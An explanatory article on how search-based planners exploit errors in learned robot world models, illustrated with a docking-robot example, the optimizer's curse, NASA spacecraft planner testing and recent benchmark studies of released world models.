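# Using a planner to search for errors in its own world model before deployment

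## What is a planner, and how does it exploit errors in its world model?

In artificial intelligence and robotics, a planner is a procedure that searches for the actions with the best outcome. It has to compare actions that nobody has taken yet, so it relies on a world model, which predicts what follows from a given state and action. Engineers write some world models by hand, as physics simulators, and train others on recordings of past behaviour. Every world model will be wrong somewhere. A planner tends to choose plans whose outcomes the model overestimates, because such a plan can outrank a better one whose outcome the model predicts correctly. One proposed safeguard is to run the planner before deployment, carry out the plans it finds under safe conditions, and compare the results with the model's predictions.

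Suppose a robot has to reach its charging dock in the next room, and the wall between the rooms has a single doorway. Researchers use nearly this task as a benchmark, in versions called Wall and TwoRoom. The robot's world model takes the current camera image and a motor command and predicts the next image, or more often a compressed numerical description of it called a latent state. Chaining these predictions together for every command in a plan produces a rollout, which is an imagined run of the plan.

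The world model itself chooses nothing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, separate it on these grounds from policies and value functions. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state: "left of the doorway, drive right". Its value is the total reward to expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

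Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over any randomness, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a single plan is defined the same way. The robot's reward might be minus one for every second before it docks. Many planners minimize a cost instead.

As Sommer and Schilling point out in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a world model can predict where a sequence of actions leads, but it does not specify how to improve the sequence. The planner does that using a score, commonly the distance between the predicted final latent state and the latent state of the goal. This score can badly mislead the planner in TwoRoom, where a robot against the wrong side of the wall is close to the dock in a straight line but a long drive away. Sommer and Schilling replaced the distance with a learned estimate of the remaining travel,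 without changing the world model. On problems 100 steps long, one standard planner's success rate rose from 13.3% to 73.0%. With a second world model, the same replacement made little difference (52.0% before, 49.3% after). A plan can therefore fail even when every prediction behind it is right, and comparing predictions with results will not expose that kind of fault.

### One round of the cross-entropy method

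The standard planner in that comparison was the cross-entropy method (CEM). It samples plans from a proposal distribution, usually a bell curve with a mean and a spread for each action in the plan. It then keeps the best-scoring plans, refits the distribution to them and repeats.

A toy version needs one number per plan: the point along the wall, in metres, where the robot tries to cross. The real doorway runs from 2.0 to 3.0. The world model has learned the door frame badly and predicts free passage from 2.0 to 3.4. The dock lies further along on the far side, so a higher crossing point means a shorter trip, 50 − 10y seconds for a crossing at y metres. Outside the predicted gap, the model has the robot hit the wall and never arrive. One round then goes like this:

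1. Draw ten plans from the proposal distribution, which starts with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Say the draw gives 0.9, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3, 2.6, 2.8, 3.1, 3.7 and 4.2.
2. Roll each plan out in the world model. Five hit the wall. The other five arrive after 29, 27, 24, 22 and 19 seconds.
3. Keep the three fastest, which cross at 2.6, 2.8 and 3.1. These are the elites.
4. Refit the proposal distribution to the elites. Its mean moves to 2.83 and its standard deviation shrinks to about 0.2.

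If the search stopped there and returned the mean, the robot would drive through the doorway and dock after about 22 seconds, as predicted. In a second round, the three fastest of ten draws from the narrower distribution might be 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, which would move the mean to 3.1. The predicted trip would drop to 19 seconds, but the robot would actually drive into the door frame. Both rounds used the same procedure, and the second improved the plan by the only measure the search had, which was predicted trip time.

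Real searches are larger. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran CEM with its released settings of 300 plans per round, 30 kept, and 30 rounds, with each plan 25 actions long, so one search took 9,000 rollouts. A planner's search budget is the number of candidates and rounds it may use. Budgets vary widely, and Sommer and Schilling's own learned planner uses only nine rollouts per decision. Versions of CEM also differ in what they return. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) describes a version that returns the best sample from the last set of elites, and mentions others that return the mean of the final distribution. A tester should know which one a planner returns, because the mean may be a plan that the search never rolled out. If half the elites crossed at the doorway and half at a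 phantom gap further along, the mean plan would run into the wall between them.

Other planners search the space of plans differently. In its basic form, model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all the sampled plans, weighting each by an exponential of its cost, rather than keeping some and discarding the rest, as *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) explains. Gradient-based planning, which Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues study in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), starts from one plan and repeatedly adjusts its actions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest. Tree search extends predicted states step by step into a branching tree and spends its search budget on some branches rather than others. These planners may find different plans even when they use the same world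 model.

Few robots carry out a whole plan without checking the results. Under replanning, or model predictive control (MPC), the robot executes only the first part of the plan, observes the result and plans again. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) explains that new observations let the planner account for prediction errors. Replanning helps a good deal when mistakes do little harm. But it can't undo actions already taken, and it leaves the error in the model, so the robot may back away from the door frame, plan again, and drive into it a second time. If the model had misplaced the top of a staircase instead, the robot might fall before it could replan.

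### Why the winning prediction is too high

Selection produces overestimates even without a specific fault like the badly learned door frame. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

For example, a planner might choose among three plans, each with a true value of 0. The model's error on each plan is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently, so the errors average zero for every plan. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, which is +1 unless all three errors are −1. That happens one time in eight, so the highest prediction averages 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, while the chosen plan's true value is 0. With ten plans, the average highest prediction is 0.998.

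The general argument is hardly longer. Write V(p) for the true value of a plan and V̂(p) for the predicted value. Let p\* be the plan that is truly best and p̂ the one the planner picks. The planner picks the highest prediction, so V̂(p̂) is at least V̂(p\*). The errors average zero, so V̂(p\*) averages out to V(p\*). And no plan is truly better than p\*. Therefore

E[V̂(p̂)] ≥ V(p\*) ≥ E[V(p̂)],

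and the prediction for the chosen plan is, on average, at least as high as what the plan delivers.

For three equally good options and bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1, the gap is 0.85. It shrinks as the options' true values move apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaces faulty simulation results in the original article, gives a gap of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. The gap grows with the number of options. Russell and Norvig's textbook, as quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, puts it at about 2 for 30 options, and the same calculation gives about 2.9 for 300, the number in one CEM round. A planner's candidates are neither equally good nor independent, so these figures show what makes the gap grow or shrink but don't predict its size for a planner.

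If three plans are equally good, a planner that picks the overrated one gets less than it predicted but loses nothing by the choice. The choice does harm when the model rates a bad plan above a good one. Suppose the route through the door is worth 8 and the model rates it at 8. Plans that run at the wall are worth 0, but the model rates one in a hundred of them at 10 and the rest at about −0.1, so that the errors again average zero. If the search finds a wall plan rated 10, the planner chooses it over the door and the robot hits the wall. A search that samples ten wall plans finds an overrated one about 10% of the time. The chance rises to 63% with 100 samples and 95% with 300, so searching more makes the robot more likely to hit the wall.

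Smith and Winkler proposed correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which shrink each one towards what was plausible beforehand. The correction works only as well as the likely size of the errors is known. In their setting, errors come from limited information, so a second independent analysis would err differently. A trained world model's errors are usually built in, so repeating a query returns the same wrong answer. This consistency also means that a tester can find an error before deployment and reproduce it afterwards.

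### Model exploitation and adversarial plans

Model exploitation means preferring a plan because the model wrongly predicts a good outcome for it. This requires no intent, only ranking and selecting plans. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if it reaches the goal in the model's prediction but fails when the robot carries it out. A plan that does reach the goal when carried out is genuine. The term "adversarial" comes from image recognition, where researchers can optimise a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier labels it a tabby cat. In the toy example, crossing at 2.83 is genuine and crossing at 3.1 is adversarial. The second round of search turned the genuine plan into the adversarial one. Tian and colleagues observed the same change in released world models, on about half of the solved problems in one case.

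For a given task and set of policies, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two world models, such as a learned model and the true dynamics, as exploitable if they rank two of the policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that if policies may change their behaviour over time, any two world models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. For practical purposes, then, an imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true dynamics.

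That theorem shows that a reversal exists, but not whether a particular planner, starting from a particular state with a budget of 9,000 rollouts, will find it. That depends on the planner's reach, the set of plans and states that its search can find within its budget. *Towards Safe World Models*, a review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes the related point that the planner's search distribution determines which parts of the learned dynamics matter most. For example, a large error in predictions about the ceiling is harmless to a robot whose plans never involve the ceiling.

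### Safety proofs assume a world model

Some researchers hope to replace at least some testing with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification "relative to the world model". The proof therefore doesn't rule out errors in the model itself. If the model wrongly puts the edge of the doorway at 3.4 metres, a verifier can still validly prove from it that a robot crossing at 3.1 clears the frame.

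This has happened in a small way with a learned model. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, built a system that learns the rules of an unfamiliar video game by playing it, writes them as a formal model, and proves statements about the game in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They made two levels unwinnable by setting the limit on actions just below the minimum needed to win. In all six runs the system proved its level unwinnable under the learned rules, and Lean accepted the proofs. Yet in two of the runs the system got that minimum wrong, putting it at 20 actions instead of 19 in one and 47 instead of 36 in the other (one of the 11 extra actions is a difference in bookkeeping). The learned rules left out moves that the shortest routes use.

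The verdict "unwinnable" was still correct both times, but partly by luck, because the budgets happened to be 18 and 35. If the budget on the first level had been 19, the verdict would have been false, and the same rules would still have supported a valid proof of it. If the proof were about accidents instead of wins, it would be a safety proof, a guarantee that no sequence of actions within some limit leads to harm. That guarantee would rest on a model that lacks the actions that lead to harm.

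Safeguards short of proof also depend on the world model. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that a safety filter, which blocks actions it predicts to be dangerous, can become overconfident in unsafe regions when the model's predictions are wrong. Adding a planner makes model errors more dangerous. Suppose a planner searches for the fastest plan that a verifier will certify. If that plan is certified only because of an error in the model, the planner will still select it. The proof can't reveal the error because it takes the model as a premise, so someone has to compare the model with the world.

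### The reach of a tester

Testers can only report the errors they come across. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a fault in the robot's model, and engineers try 100 plans at random. They have about a 1% chance of hitting the fault. A planner that rolls out 9,000 candidates has a 59% chance of including such a plan in a single search, even if it samples at random, and CEM concentrates its samples on plans that score well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* raises the same problem for testing in general, since an adversary may search harder than the testers did. With a planner, the deployed system does this searching itself, so no outside adversary is needed. Testers can't easily catch up by running more trials, because a rollout takes a moment of computing, while a physical trial takes minutes and may destroy the robot.

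Testers can use the planner to search for these errors. They run the same search, with the same budget, inside the world model, and reserve expensive trials for the plans the planner selects. This is an on-policy check because it tests the world model on the plans and states that the planner itself produces. (The planner and model together act as a policy because they determine what the robot does in each state.) To judge what would really happen, testers use a reference, which may be a physical trial, a better simulator or an expert's judgement.

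Using the planner as the tester is attractive because the tester is then guaranteed to search as well as the system under test. But it may not find the same errors as error-hunting, a search whose objective is to find wrong predictions, because nothing leads a planner to propose a route that its model wrongly rules out, such as the moves missing from Pan and colleagues' game.

### Two senses of "model checking"

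In computer science, "model checking" already refers to a branch of formal verification, so it would be a confusing name for all this. The model there is a formal description of a system as a set of states and the transitions between them. A program searches it exhaustively for violations of a stated property, such as "the robot never enters the stairwell". If it finds a violation, it can usually return the sequence of steps that leads there. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds in the model, but the search does not check whether the model matches the world.

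Pan and colleagues did something close to this with one of their puzzle games. They checked a proof that a level is unsolvable against a complete map of the level, taken from the game's own program, with 7,500 configurations and 52,500 transitions. The level is small enough to map completely, and the map is exact because the game's program defines the level. The robot's world is too large to map completely, and no program defines it. Even if each of the robot's 25 commands allowed only eight directions, there would be about 4 × 10²² possible plans, of which CEM samples 9,000. A formal model checker can merge plans that lead to the same state, but that helps little when the states are continuous and come from camera images.

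An on-policy check covers far fewer cases and instead tests whether the model was right about the plans the planner chose. The robot with the misplaced door frame would pass a formal check that its chosen route clears the frame, because the route does clear it in the robot's model, but it would fail the on-policy check at the first trial.

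## How is a planner run against its own world model before deployment?

The check takes six steps. The examples again use the docking robot, whose model predicts free passage up to 3.4 metres along the wall, although the real doorway ends at 3.0 metres.

1. Freeze the planner with its deployment settings. These include the search budget, the length of a plan, how much of it the robot executes before replanning, and whether the search returns its best sample or a mean. A shorter search would save time, but it tests a different planner, and success can move either way. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, used a task called Push-T, in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block into place. A single plan succeeded in 12.5% of episodes after a search of 320 candidates and in 67.4% after one of 9,000. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues saw success fall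 from 54% after 10 rounds of search to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60.

2. Draw start states and goals from the work the robot will do. If every test starts in the middle of the room with the doorway straight ahead, the planner may have no reason to cut close to the frame. Goals matter as much as starts. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, give the example of a microwave oven whose model reaches an error state if someone starts it with the door open. A formal model checker with no goal reports that sequence as a fault. A planner with the goal of heating food would never propose it, because it doesn't heat the food. Engineers who chase such reports may restrict the model needlessly and overlook faults that the planner does reach. The price of fixing a goal is that the result covers only that goal, so testers need many.

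3. Run the search, and record the plan, the predicted outcome and the random seed before any trial begins. CEM samples at random, so two searches from the same start can return different plans, one through the doorway and one into the frame. Testers have to choose how many searches to run from each start. With only one, they may test the good plan and deploy the bad one.

4. Carry out the plan in a reference, from the same start state. If the robot starts a few centimetres off, nobody can tell an error in the model from an error in the set-up. Zhang and Li restored each recorded start on three tasks, repeated the plan, and got the same outcome every time. They also found a fault in a reference. The Wall simulator divided by zero when the agent moved straight up or down into the border wall, and returned an undefined position. This spoiled two of their hand-built test sequences in every episode,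 though none of the planner's own.

5. Measure the gap between the predicted and the true outcome. The latent distance can mislead testers as it misled the planner in TwoRoom, so Zhang and Li used each task's success test instead. In the simplest case, the true cost is J = d(x, g)/τ, where x is the state the plan really reaches, g is the goal, and τ is the largest distance that still counts as success. A plan succeeds exactly when J is below 1. If the robot has to stop within 0.1 metres of the dock and gets stuck at the door frame 4 metres away, J is 40, where the model predicted about 0.

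6. Decide what gap blocks deployment, before seeing the results. Testers who set the limit afterwards can always find one that the planner meets. An average is a poor criterion, because one fall down a staircase disappears among a hundred trips that ran two seconds late. Limits should reflect harm. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, describe tests of a planner on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite (EO-1). They could tolerate a missed observation, but not a danger to the spacecraft.

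A failed trial doesn't yet show that a prediction was wrong, since the score may be at fault. To separate the two, Zhang and Li measured how well the score picked among the candidates in the planner's last round of search:

regret = Σ(J of the top-scored candidate − J of the best) / Σ(average J − J of the best)

The sums run over all episodes. The regret is 0 if the score always picks the best candidate and 1 if it does no better than a random pick. On PointMaze, where a ball has to roll through a U-shaped maze, the regret was 0.61. Zhang and Li then applied the same score to the states the candidates really reached, which is equivalent to using a perfect world model. The regret fell to 0.06 on PointMaze, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on Push-T.

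### What can serve as a reference

The planner and its model can only supply candidates. In Tian and colleagues' tests on Wall, the predicted cost distinguished failing plans from working ones about as well as chance, because the search had lowered it for both. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, saw "little point in validating the model against itself". Their planner was part of the Remote Agent, an AI system that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft for a few days in May 1999.

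Recordings held back from training may not be independent enough either, because they can contain the same errors as the training data. Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data, in which the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model's error on validation data looked normal, but the planner still exploited the mistake. A good reference therefore must not share the model's errors.

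Physical trials share none of the model's errors about how the world works, though a trial in a tidy test room is weak evidence of how a robot will perform in a cluttered hallway. They are also slow, because every run occupies the hardware and needs resets and supervision. For *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 6,500 reference runs in simulators and 400 on a physical humanoid robot. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that engineers could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of Deep Space 1's best ground testbeds, which included spare flight hardware.

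Simulators are cheaper, and the simplest of the Remote Agent's ran at seven times real speed. But a simulator shares the model's errors if both come from the same source. On EO-1's faster test computers, the simulator compared plans with the constraints in the planner's own model, which can reveal plans that violate those constraints but not errors in the constraints themselves. The team therefore wrote a separate safety monitor, without using the planner's models, that read the actual spacecraft commands. On the flight testbeds, they used an independently developed simulator that covered systems missing from the planner's model. Even so, the safety monitor's constraints came from the same expert review as the planner's model, so both could have missed a hazard that the review overlooked.

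EO-1's engineers also generated some of the checks in the next layer of software from the planner's model, and an example in their paper shows the weakness of this approach. According to the paper's text, an instrument's cover must be open during a calibration, but the planner's model and the generated check both require it to be closed. This may be a mistake in the paper, but if the model was wrong, the check could not have caught the error because it was generated from that model.

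*WorldFailBench* gives reason for caution about using a second learned world model in place of a simulator. It ran the same robot policies from matched starts in seven world models and in a reference. In one set of tests, Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate in the reference was lower in the second scene, for example because an object had moved. The world models understated this drop in 95.2% of cases. They also got the kind of failure wrong. In one example, the real policy dropped a cloth, while the model showed it trying to pick up the basket. Both runs failed, so a tester who compared only success and failure would have counted them as agreeing.

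Experts can judge plans that are too dangerous to try. For EO-1, engineers compared the planner's command sequences with those that human operators had sent for the same requests. If two commands came in a different order, the model might lack a constraint. Staff from several areas of operations reviewed the comparisons, according to *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005). This method draws on real experience, but it only covers requests that someone has already carried out. It also takes a lot of staff time. In a typical Remote Agent test cycle, running the cases and automatic checks took 0.1 work-weeks out of 5.6, and people spent the rest maintaining tests, reading results and handling bug reports. Experts also share the model's errors if they helped to write it or relied on the same documents.

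The least demanding option is to train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This requires no trial, but models trained on the same data can agree on the same mistake. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a driving planner that avoided no obstacles unless it received privileged coordinates at run time. Disagreement among its models identified obstacles no better than chance, so it gave no warning of the problem. On Wall, Tian and colleagues raised the success rate from 39% to 61% by penalising disagreement among five predictors during the search, while a model fine-tuned on corrected data reached 82%. Testers can use disagreement to decide which plans to try first, but a trial is still needed when the models agree.

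Most teams will have to combine references. Remote Agent engineers ran many scenarios on their cheapest testbeds, the likeliest faults on a better one, and mainly the expected mission on the best. Testers of the docking robot could similarly run thousands of plans in a simulator and try the worst ones in the hallway. They should also try some randomly chosen plans there, because the simulator may have the same misplaced door frame as the model, in which case plans that exploit the error would not look bad in simulation.

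### Testing the actions the robot will execute

A check can mislead if it scores a plan that the robot won't follow. Zhang and Li executed both the top-scored candidate and the unscored mean that their planners return. After a small search on Wall with the DINO-WM world model, the mean succeeded in 16.0% of episodes and the top-scored candidate in 22.9%. On PointMaze with JEPA-WM, the mean did better, at 61.8% against 56.2%. The difference was under three percentage points after the full search of 9,000 candidates, but a tester can't know in advance that it will be that small.

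Replanning creates a larger mismatch. Suppose the robot plans 25 moves, executes five and plans again, and the score counts only the predicted position after move 25. A plan that waits for five moves and then hurries scores as well as one that sets off at once, provided both end at the dock. The robot may therefore wait for five moves every time it plans and never reach the dock, even if all its predictions are correct.

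Vesessook and Yang studied this kind of mismatch in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026). Their planner optimised H steps but executed only the first K before replanning. Scoring the predicted state at step H could make a usable model look bad, because the robot never carried out the plan as far as step H. Scoring the state at step K instead repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom. On the broader set of standard tasks, the repair came largely from running costs, which score every step instead of only the last.

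Better timing was not enough when the route to the goal was deceptive. On a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the best objective of this kind reached 26.5%. A system that set intermediate waypoints and used a local controller to move between them reached 78.8% to 92.7%, although a simple method that retrieved the nearest match also did well. Vesessook and Yang recommend that benchmarks report how often the planner replans, the step at which the score applies, and how the planner's output controls the robot.

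If a robot replans, testers should compare the predicted and actual results after each part of the plan it executes, let the planner plan again, and continue until the episode ends. Checking only the first decision misses the states that the robot reaches through its own earlier mistakes. Zhang and Li's comparison of candidates has this limit because they collected the candidates at the first decision of each episode.

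It also helps to follow some plans to the end without replanning, because replanning can hide bad plans. On PointMaze with JEPA-WM, the small search succeeded 89.6% of the time with replanning and the large one 91.0%. Without replanning, the rates were 61.8% and 77.1%. Replanning had rescued many bad plans, but it could not do so where a mistake can't be undone, such as a fall down a staircase.

### Inspecting the plans that the search rejected

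Executing the chosen plan can't reveal a good plan that the model scored too low, so testers also have to examine the plans the search rejected. Zhang and Li did this by executing all 64 candidates in the last round of the small search. On PointMaze with JEPA-WM, at least one candidate reached the goal in 90.3% of episodes, while the top-scored one did so in 56.2%. The method requires returning to exactly the same start 64 times, which is easy in a simulator but tedious in a physical environment.

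If people can read the states in the search, they can check many predictions without executing anything. *Beyond Value*, by Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, adapts CheckList, a rule-based method for testing language software, to an agent that plays a strategy game called Tug-of-War. Players buy buildings, which produce troops that march on the enemy's bases. Before each wave of troops, the agent builds a search tree two moves deep, using a learned model to predict the state of the game 30 seconds after each pair of moves. Testers write rules that correct predictions should satisfy, and a database query finds every violation on both chosen and rejected branches.

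Some rules apply to a single state, such as the rule that troops of one type can't exist without a building that produces them. Others apply to a transition, such as the rule that a base never regains health. A third kind uses symmetry, such as the rule that swapping the top and bottom lanes of the map should also swap the predictions. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against a range of opponents, and the developers tried the method on one game that it lost. The search trees contained 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the health of one enemy base rose by more than five points.

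Lam and colleagues then gave the tool to seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the game. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students wrote 126 rules in the rest of a two-hour session. Of these, 98 followed from the game's constraints, 12 described things that usually hold, and 16 were wrong. About two-thirds of the usable rules were original rather than adapted from the examples provided. So people can learn to write such rules quickly, but the study had no comparison group, so it's unclear whether another method would have found more.

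Checking predictions against a rule catches impossible ones but not plausible mistakes. The rule "No route passes through a wall on the floor plan" would catch the crossing at 3.1 metres, as long as the floor plan is right and the model's states include a readable position. Lam and colleagues exclude planners that search over latent states because those states aren't readable. The search tree is also incomplete. A learned ranking cut the agent's options, which could number in the thousands, to 20 or fewer before the model predicted any results, so the tree may omit the best move.

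### Two spacecraft planners

Decades ago, NASA engineers were already running planners with hand-written models on large sets of generated problems. To test the Remote Agent's planner, Smith and colleagues described its possible problems with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera and the time needed to turn the spacecraft. They could not test every combination, so they used one set of 126 cases that covered every pair of the chosen values. Another 119 cases each changed a single value in a problem the planner could already solve, which made failures easier to explain. One program checked that the planner found a plan in time, and another compared its plans with requirements that spacecraft experts had reviewed. Running and analysing 289 cases took six work-weeks.

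The two sets exposed 129 defects, and other tests and development work exposed 64 more. The two sets caught 88% of the known defects that led to wrong or missing plans, but only about half of those in the interfaces and the planning engine. One defect they missed depended on three values together: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation window, and the length of a turn. Tests that cover every pair of values can still miss a combination of three, and engineers found this defect by luck. Later, the team looked for places where the planner was likely to fail, rather than sampling its expected work. They worked out by hand 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 cases at and around them, which exposed two more bugs.

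They had also concentrated on a 12-hour and a six-day mission. About two months before the flight, mission managers ruled out switching off the camera and cut the engine time, so the six-day mission shrank to two days. Most of the testing had therefore gone into a mission that the spacecraft never flew. Smith and colleagues are inconsistent about the effect, writing in one place that the new mission exposed no new bugs and in another that its tighter schedule caused new failures to find a plan in time.

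The planner showed no faults in flight, but an anomaly elsewhere in the system ended the two-day run early, and a new six-hour scenario was needed to complete the experiment. Nicola Muscettola, one of the planner's developers, told McHale that the bug had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. Thorough testing of a planner's choices provides little evidence that the software carrying them out will work.

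EO-1's planner began making science observations on its own in January 2004. Cichy and colleagues calculated that testing just two values for each parameter would require over 68 billion test cases, each lasting a few hours. Like the Remote Agent team, they started from an expected mission and varied it, drawing most parameter values from the normal range and some from the extremes. They also changed the simulated spacecraft's state without warning while it was carrying out a plan. In the first six months of testing, the agent went through more than six years of simulated operations.

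Before a version could fly, it had to complete a year of simulated operations on ordinary computers, a month on closer copies of the flight computer and a week on the flight testbeds, all without an identified failure. Most of the required failure-free operation was therefore on the least realistic platform. Cichy and colleagues don't say how many defects the tests found, so the number can't be compared with the Remote Agent's.

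Tran and colleagues report that several anomalies still occurred in flight. In addition to testing, a separate layer of software checked each command against the spacecraft's current state before sending it, and the flight software could reject any command that would endanger the spacecraft.

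## What happens when planners are run against released world models?

Learned world models are much harder to inspect than the planning models that NASA's engineers could read and correct by hand. Published benchmarks for learned models usually report how often an agent reaches its goal with replanning, so readers learn little from them about any single search. In November 2026, Tian and colleagues examined single searches by running two standard planners on three world models that other groups had released, then carrying out the resulting plans in the simulators that define the tasks.

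All three models predict latent states from images and actions. DINO-WM uses the features of a pretrained image encoder, which stays fixed during training. Terver, Yang and colleagues compared many variants of this design in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025) and released the best ones as JEPA-WM. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues instead trained the encoder and the predictor together in *LeWorldModel* (2026). Their model, LeWM, has only 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics card.

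The tasks were Wall, TwoRoom, Push-T and PointMaze, plus two with robot arms. In Cube, an arm has to move a cube to a target. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a given pose.

### Executing the plan after every round

A CEM search on these models runs for 30 rounds. After every round, Tian and colleagues took the plan the planner would have returned if it had stopped there and executed it from the start state. If the plan works after round 8 but fails after round 30, the search found a good plan and then discarded it. Executing only the final plan would show the failure, but not whether the search had ever found anything better.

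The adversarial rate is the share of problems on which the final plan fails, out of those the planner solved at some round. With CEM and DINO-WM on Wall, the planner solved 122 of 148 problems at some round, and its final plan failed on 64 of those, a rate of 52%. The final plan worked on the other 58, which is 39% of all 148. The rate excludes the 26 problems that no round solved, so a planner can have a low rate and still fail often.

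For each combination, the table gives the number of solved problems that the final plan lost, with the adversarial rate in brackets.

| Task | World model | Lost with CEM | Lost with MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 64 of 122 (52%) | 75 of 111 (68%) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 (14%) | 35 of 110 (32%) |
| Reacher | LeWM | 64 of 137 (47%) | not tested |
| Cube | LeWM | 25 of 152 (16%) | 25 of 151 (17%) |
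| TwoRoom | LeWM | 12 of 165 (7%) | 13 of 185 (7%) |
| Push-T | LeWM | 15 of 178 (8%) | not tested |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 (6%) | not tested |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 0 of 46 (0%) | not tested |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0 of 50 (0%) | not tested |

Seven of the thirteen combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Both planners and all three models appear among the seven, so the larger losses aren't limited to one planner or model. The small rates are harder to interpret because a plan that ends just inside the permitted distance after one round and just outside it after another counts as lost, even if the model is only slightly wrong.

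The same planner with the same kind of model can perform very differently on different tasks. CEM with DINO-WM lost half of its solved problems on Wall and none on Push-T or PointMaze. Agrawal and colleagues' earlier view that CEM is comparatively robust to model error, based on 50 PointMaze trajectories, therefore holds up on PointMaze but not on Wall.

### How a longer search makes the plan worse

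On Wall, CEM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost, which the planner tries to minimize, kept falling even as the success rate declined. Over a 30-round search, it dropped by a factor of 30 to 200 on Wall, Cube and TwoRoom.

Tian and colleagues also computed a true cost by applying the planner's own distance measure to the image the simulator actually reached. On Wall, this cost fell for the first 11 rounds and then rose. The true and predicted costs use the same distance to the same goal, so the widening gap between them must come from the predictions. Success declined much less on the other two tasks, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom.

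They also executed 50 candidates from a single round on Wall and compared predicted with true costs. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did. This is probably because the early rounds remove the obviously bad plans. The remaining plans all seem to end near the goal, and much of the difference between their predicted costs comes from the model's error. In the second round of the docking robot's search, for example, the planner preferred one crossing point to another only because the model had misplaced the door frame.

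Gradient-based planning can run into the same divergence. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied it on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze. They saved 720 states at which the robot replans, and executed the plan from each after different numbers of updates. The executed error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 updates, then stalled, at 22.8 after 30 updates and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, so the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The later updates were mostly wasted, but they didn't do real damage as the later rounds did on Wall.

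### Lost plans and missed plans

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, reach a different diagnosis of the failures on Wall. They wrote a script that drives the agent through the door to the goal, then computed the planner's predicted cost for the script's actions. In 19 of CEM's 25 failures, the scripted route had a lower predicted cost than every candidate in the final round, so the search had failed to find a successful route that the model scored as better.

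Both diagnoses can be true of the same failure. Suppose an early, working plan has a predicted cost of 0.30, the final, failing plan has 0.10, and the scripted route has 0.05. The search dropped the working plan because the model overrated the failing one, and the search also missed the scripted route, which the model rated better still. The two studies may also have used different versions of DINO-WM, since CEM solved 61% of Jia and colleagues' problems but only 39% of Tian and colleagues'.

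A diagnosis that the search missed a good plan suggests that more search should help, but it didn't help much in Tian and colleagues' tests on Wall. CEM reached 45% with three times as many candidates per round, and it got worse with twice as many rounds. Jia and colleagues warn that their label doesn't guarantee that a larger search will succeed.

The studies agree on Push-T. With DINO-WM, 29 of CEM's 34 failures on the official test episodes were missed solutions, which fits the low adversarial rates there. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, Jia and colleagues found overrated plans in every case they examined. In all 67 of CEM's failures with DINO-WM, the search had evaluated at least one candidate that the model rated at least as highly as a known solution. In the typical failure, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost had a true cost 2.3 times the prediction.

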